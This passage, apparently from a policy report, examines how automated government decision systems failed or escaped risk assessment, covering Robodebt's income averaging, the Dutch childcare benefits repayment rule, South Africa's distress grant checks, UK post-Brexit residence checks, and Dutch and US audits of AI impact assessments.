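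Faulty data used in a repairable decision can also be reused in one that is much harder to repair. The British government plans to use travel data to withdraw residence rights from EU citizens who no longer live in the UK continuously, according to Antena 3's *Marea Britanie începe să retragă drepturile de rezidență post-Brexit ale cetățenilor UE*, which cites The Guardian. The plan concerns people with pre-settled status, a provisional right of residence that 1.4 million people hold. The3million, a group that campaigns for EU citizens, has described one person's travel data, which included two outward flights with no return between them and journeys to different destinations on the same day.

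The Home Office will begin with people it believes left more than five years ago, and says it will consider the reasons for long absences. More of these people will have left than in HMRC's case, so the share of wrong matches should be lower than HMRC's 61%. But HMRC could correct its mistakes by paying arrears, and most of the parents were still in the country to receive them. The Home Office should therefore audit a random sample of its matches before it withdraws anyone's status.

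## What inquiries and audits found about earlier assessments

HMRC began its rollout without the payroll check that had spared some families in the pilot. Officials in Australia, the Netherlands and South Africa continued despite explicit warnings about their benefit systems. Only the Dutch system included a model trained on past data, but an AI system in any of these offices would have relied on the same repayment rules and outdated records.

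### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used the Robodebt scheme to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission into it, found that the scheme did not produce accurate results or comply with the law on calculating income.

The main fault was *income averaging*. The government spread a person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights, much as Michigan did with quarterly wages, but the benefit depended on what the person had earned in each fortnight.

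Suppose a benefit pays $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $200. A cleaner earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims the benefit for the other 13 fortnights. She has no income while claiming, so she correctly receives $7,800. Averaging spreads her $26,000 over the whole year, which treats her as earning $1,000 every fortnight and cuts her benefit to $200. She then appears to have been entitled to only $2,600 and to owe $5,200, although she reported everything correctly.

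Averaging gives the right answer for someone whose pay never changes. But people who claim unemployment benefits for part of a year have usually just lost or found a job, so the method was least reliable for the people the government used it on.

The government had a correct legal assessment eight months before the first debts. According to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, the Department of Human Services described the scheme in an internal minute in June 2014 and did not identify the law as an obstacle. It told the Department of Social Services about the plan that October, but did not share the work. Social Services asked for legal advice anyway, and learned in November that averaging "did not accord with legislation". Holmes found no evidence that anyone passed this on to Human Services at the time.

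The lawyers didn't need an error rate to reach this conclusion. The law required debts to be calculated from the income for each fortnight, so a debt based only on an average was unlawful even if the amount was correct. During those months, assessing whether averaging was lawful was more urgent than estimating how often it gave the wrong amount.

Passing on the advice might not have been enough. In her preface to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes described the lengths to which public servants went "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings". She also found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. The same managers could easily have hidden an assessment form sent to them.

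More warnings came after the launch. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme continued despite several inquiries by oversight bodies and numerous tribunal decisions against income averaging. Each decision could cancel one person's debt while the government went on averaging everyone else's income. A permit agency could avoid this by pausing any rule a tribunal rejects until someone outside the project has checked whether other refusals depend on it.

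The government raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The average was at most about $4,300 per person, which an assessor might well have rated as a moderate loss that a refund could repair. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced every debt based on averaging to zero, according to APRA's *Overview of Final Report* (2024). But the commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

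### The Dutch childcare benefits case

Enbergs and colleagues showed how suspicion spread through the Dutch tax administration. The size of the harm depended largely on a repayment rule unrelated to software. Parents received childcare benefit in advance and later had to prove that they had paid their own share of the costs. If they couldn't account for even a small part, the administration could reclaim the whole year's benefit. The country's highest administrative court upheld this "all or nothing" approach until October 2019.

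The risk model scored applications, and the scores helped determine whose files staff examined. One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. DutchNews.nl (2024) describes algorithms as central to identifying potential fraudsters and reports that thousands of people were wrongly accused.

A simple example separates the two causes. Suppose 1,000 families each receive €10,000 and can't account for €200 of the costs, and the model picks 100 of them for examination:

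| Selection | Repayment rule | Families examined | Total they must repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk model | All or nothing | 100 | €1,000,000 |
| Random | All or nothing | 100 | €1,000,000 |
| Risk model | Only the unproven part | 100 | €20,000 |

Random selection would have removed the discrimination in who was examined, but it would have ruined just as many families. A proportionate repayment rule would have made each repayment 98% smaller but left the discrimination in place. An assessment of the model alone could have caught the use of nationality and still missed the repayment rule that made being selected so harmful.

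Here too, a lawyer inside the tax administration, Sandra Palmen, had advised in March 2017 that it had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her managers didn't follow the advice, which became public only in 2020. That December a parliamentary committee concluded, in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), that the failure extended beyond the tax administration to ministers, parliament and the courts. A better risk score for the model would probably not have been enough, because the people who might have acted on it had already accepted the repayment rule.

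The government later promised each recognised victim at least €30,000. The money can replace a reclaimed benefit and pay off some of the resulting debts, but it can't give back the years that children spent in state care. Payment has also been slow. *Dutch gov't overambitious; Budgets for social problems often unused* (NL Times, 2024) reports that in May 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit found the tax administration wasn't equipped to compensate the victims. It lacked staff, its computer systems were outdated and the rules were complex.

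An agency that calls its mistakes reversible should therefore show that it has the staff to reverse them. If an official needs ten hours to correct one wrongful refusal, the permit agency's 980 mistakes a year require 9,800 hours, or about six full-time officials. Without those officials, some people will lose jobs and homes because of refusals that looked reversible at launch.

### South Africa's distress grant

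South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant, introduced in May 2020, now pays R370 a month to working-age adults with little or no income. The social security agency, SASSA, checks each applicant against government databases and then bank records. Under the rules that campaigners challenged in court, people could apply only online, and SASSA refused anyone whose account had received more than R624 in the month.

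In January 2025 High Court judge Twala (2025) declared both automated checks unconstitutional in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*. The parties accepted that the databases were unreliable, since people stayed on the unemployment or student aid lists after they had left those schemes. The bank check treated every deposit as income. If a woman with no income let a neighbour without a bank account receive R700 through hers, SASSA would refuse her the grant.

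SASSA knew about this weakness. Twala noted that SASSA's own reports had described the bank check as "a blunt instrument and inhuman". He concluded that the government kept using it to reduce the number of recipients and save money. The National Treasury argued that no other method could prove people's means as reliably for a grant this large, and that appeals would correct wrongful exclusions. The first argument has some merit, because the government has to check millions of claims and self-declared income invites fraud.

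The second point fails because the regulations barred applicants from submitting new evidence on appeal. The tribunal therefore saw the same records that had led to the refusal, and the government's lawyers conceded that the process was too narrow. Roberts (2026) reports the campaigners' figures of a 33% error rate in the databases and a 99% rejection rate for appeals. If those figures are right, an agency could cite the 1% success rate of appeals as proof of its accuracy, even though appeals were very unlikely to reveal a mistake.

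The campaigners also cited a 2021 report which suggested that SASSA was wrongly rejecting 35% of eligible people, or 4.5 million out of 13 million. The unemployment data it used were more than a year old. Twala recorded this as part of their argument but didn't rule on the figure. The figure also predates the stricter rules of April 2022, so it doesn't measure how many people the current checks exclude.

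Those rules lowered the income limit from R595 to R350 and allowed only online applications. Applications fell from more than 15.8 million in March 2022 to 8.1 million in April, and approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. SASSA approved 69% of applications in both months, so a manager who watched only the approval rate would have missed that five million fewer people were getting the grant. Some of them had incomes above the new limit, but no error rate includes people who couldn't apply online.

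The government appealed the January 2025 judgment and told the Supreme Court of Appeal in August 2026 that carrying it out could cost up to R139 billion a year, according to allAfrica's *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*. This figure includes expanding the grant as well as correcting wrongful refusals. Paying R370 a month to another 4.5 million people would cost about R20 billion a year. The judges reserved their decision and may yet overturn the judgment. The social development department later told MPs that it was still waiting for the ruling before finalising its plans for permanent income support, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*.

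### How many systems have an assessment

In these three cases somebody had at least written down a warning, but many AI systems have no risk assessment at all. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) covers 70 organisations, which reported 433 AI systems in use, on trial or abandoned. The full Dutch version, Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), reports that the organisations had a risk assessment for 132 (46%) of the 287 systems in use or on trial, had none for 81, and didn't know whether they had one for the other 74. They had no assessment for a third of the systems they themselves considered high-risk.

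The situation may be worse than this, because the auditors relied on what the organisations told them and didn't check the quality of any assessment. Most of the assessments were about privacy, so they may not have estimated how often a system would make a wrong decision. However, some of the systems without an assessment were early experiments. Several organisations planned to assess a system only when they began using it. That is reasonable if the trial can't affect anyone, but by then they may have spent too much to want to stop.

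The organisations also disagreed about what counts as high-risk. Three used AI to compare fingerprints, and one rated it minimal risk, one limited and one high. The difference could be legitimate, because the AI Act classifies a system by its use. But a high rating brings strict duties. DutchNews.nl reports that the Court of Audit's spokesman, Ewout Irrgang, told a broadcaster there was "a drive not to classify AI systems as risky".

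The Netherlands Court of Audit's earlier *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* looked at individual systems and found that responsible use was possible but didn't always happen. Since 2022 the auditors have included AI in their annual audits. They rate each safeguard as effective, partly effective or ineffective, then rate the remaining risk. According to *Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government*, they always rate the remaining risk as high if the safeguards are ineffective, so an agency can't get a low rating just because nobody has complained.

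Canada's published assessments can't show how many systems should have been assessed but weren't. Counting those systems requires a full list of the systems in use.

American agencies compile such lists. In December 2024, under an earlier set of rules, they reported impact assessments for more than 80% of the AI uses that could affect people's rights or safety, according to the CIO Council's *AI in Action*. The Treasury's inspector general examined five high-impact systems that help select work for the IRS, the tax authority. ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026) reports that two of them had no documented impact assessment. Four had no records of data quality tests, although staff said they had done the checks. All five drew on a data warehouse that the IRS warns users not to rely on in place of the original records when making operational decisions.

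| Systems | Number | Share with an impact or risk assessment | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch central government, in use or on trial, 2024 | 287 | 46% | The organisations themselves |
| US uses affecting rights or safety, December 2024 | About 13% of all federal AI uses | Over 80% | The agencies themselves |
| IRS high-impact systems, 2026 | 5 | 60% | An inspector general |

The IRS result doesn't disprove the agencies' claim. If 80% of all such systems had an assessment, a random sample of five would include three or fewer assessed systems about 26% of the time, and these five weren't a random sample. GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, also found incomplete or inaccurate data in the 2022 system inventories of 15 out of 20 agencies. A share calculated from such an inventory excludes any systems the agency left off it.

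### The American deadline of April 2026

US agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the minimum safeguards for high-impact AI or stop using it. They had reported 445 high-impact uses for 2025, 215 of them at the Department of Veterans Affairs (Government Executive, 2026). MeriTalk's *DOJ says AI use cases grew nearly 31 in 2025* reports that before the deadline the FBI had not completed an impact assessment for any of its nine high-impact uses.

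After the deadline, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). Veterans Affairs had filled in the required fields for its 90 high-impact systems in operation, and had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. A NASA spokesperson said that the agency's one high-impact system had the proper safeguards, but NASA's inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished. The State Department gave no information about how people could appeal in either of its two remaining high-impact uses.

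Other agencies avoided the duties by reclassifying systems as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did this for two Microsoft office assistants. That may be correct, since an assistant that drafts emails rarely decides anyone's rights. But the practice seems common. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026), an independent website, counts 110 systems that the rules presumed to be high-impact but agencies classified as not high-impact. If its count is right, agencies rejected the presumption for about a fifth of the 555 systems it covered.

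Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, neither answered FedScoop nor published an updated inventory. Homeland Security agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people during enforcement operations and search a database for a biometric match. The department may have assessed the app without publishing the assessment, which would make it hard for people the app misidentifies to challenge it.

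### Projects that an assessment stopped

Inquiries can reveal how a warning got lost, because investigators can obtain documents and question the people who wrote them. Without the commission, few people would know that one Australian department held legal advice that could have stopped another department's scheme. But inquiries can't show how often assessments fail, because governments rarely investigate programmes that harmed no one.

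Someone who reads only the inquiries can't tell a fairly good system of assessment from a nearly useless one. Suppose 100 harmful programmes come up for assessment, and inquiries later examine the worst three that go ahead. Whether the assessments stop 80 programmes or only ten, every inquiry finds an assessment that was missing, ignored or wrong.

The evidence about stopped projects is thin. The Dutch organisations reported ending 141 AI systems. Algemene Rekenkamer gives a few of the reasons, including weak predictions and negative advice from a legal department. That advice may have prevented harm like Robodebt's on a smaller scale, but the auditors don't name the project or describe the lawyers' objections. Assessment can't explain most of the closures, since 58% of the ended systems had performed as well as expected or better, and some ended only because nobody had time to develop them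 further. Ireland's Courts Service also abandoned trials because of concerns about accuracy, completeness or risk, but it didn't publish error rates.

The four systems that Veterans Affairs withdrew may be another example. Their withdrawal shows that a deadline can make an agency act, but not that the systems were dangerous. The department may have found a serious fault, or it may have decided that the paperwork wasn't worth the effort.

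Even a detailed record would leave some doubt, because nobody observes the harm that a cancelled system would have done. An agency can reduce this doubt by testing the system on old files before deciding whether to cancel it. If the permit agency cancelled automatic refusals after such a test, it could publish the error rate and describe the test. The next agency approached by the same supplier could then compare the supplier's claims with these results.
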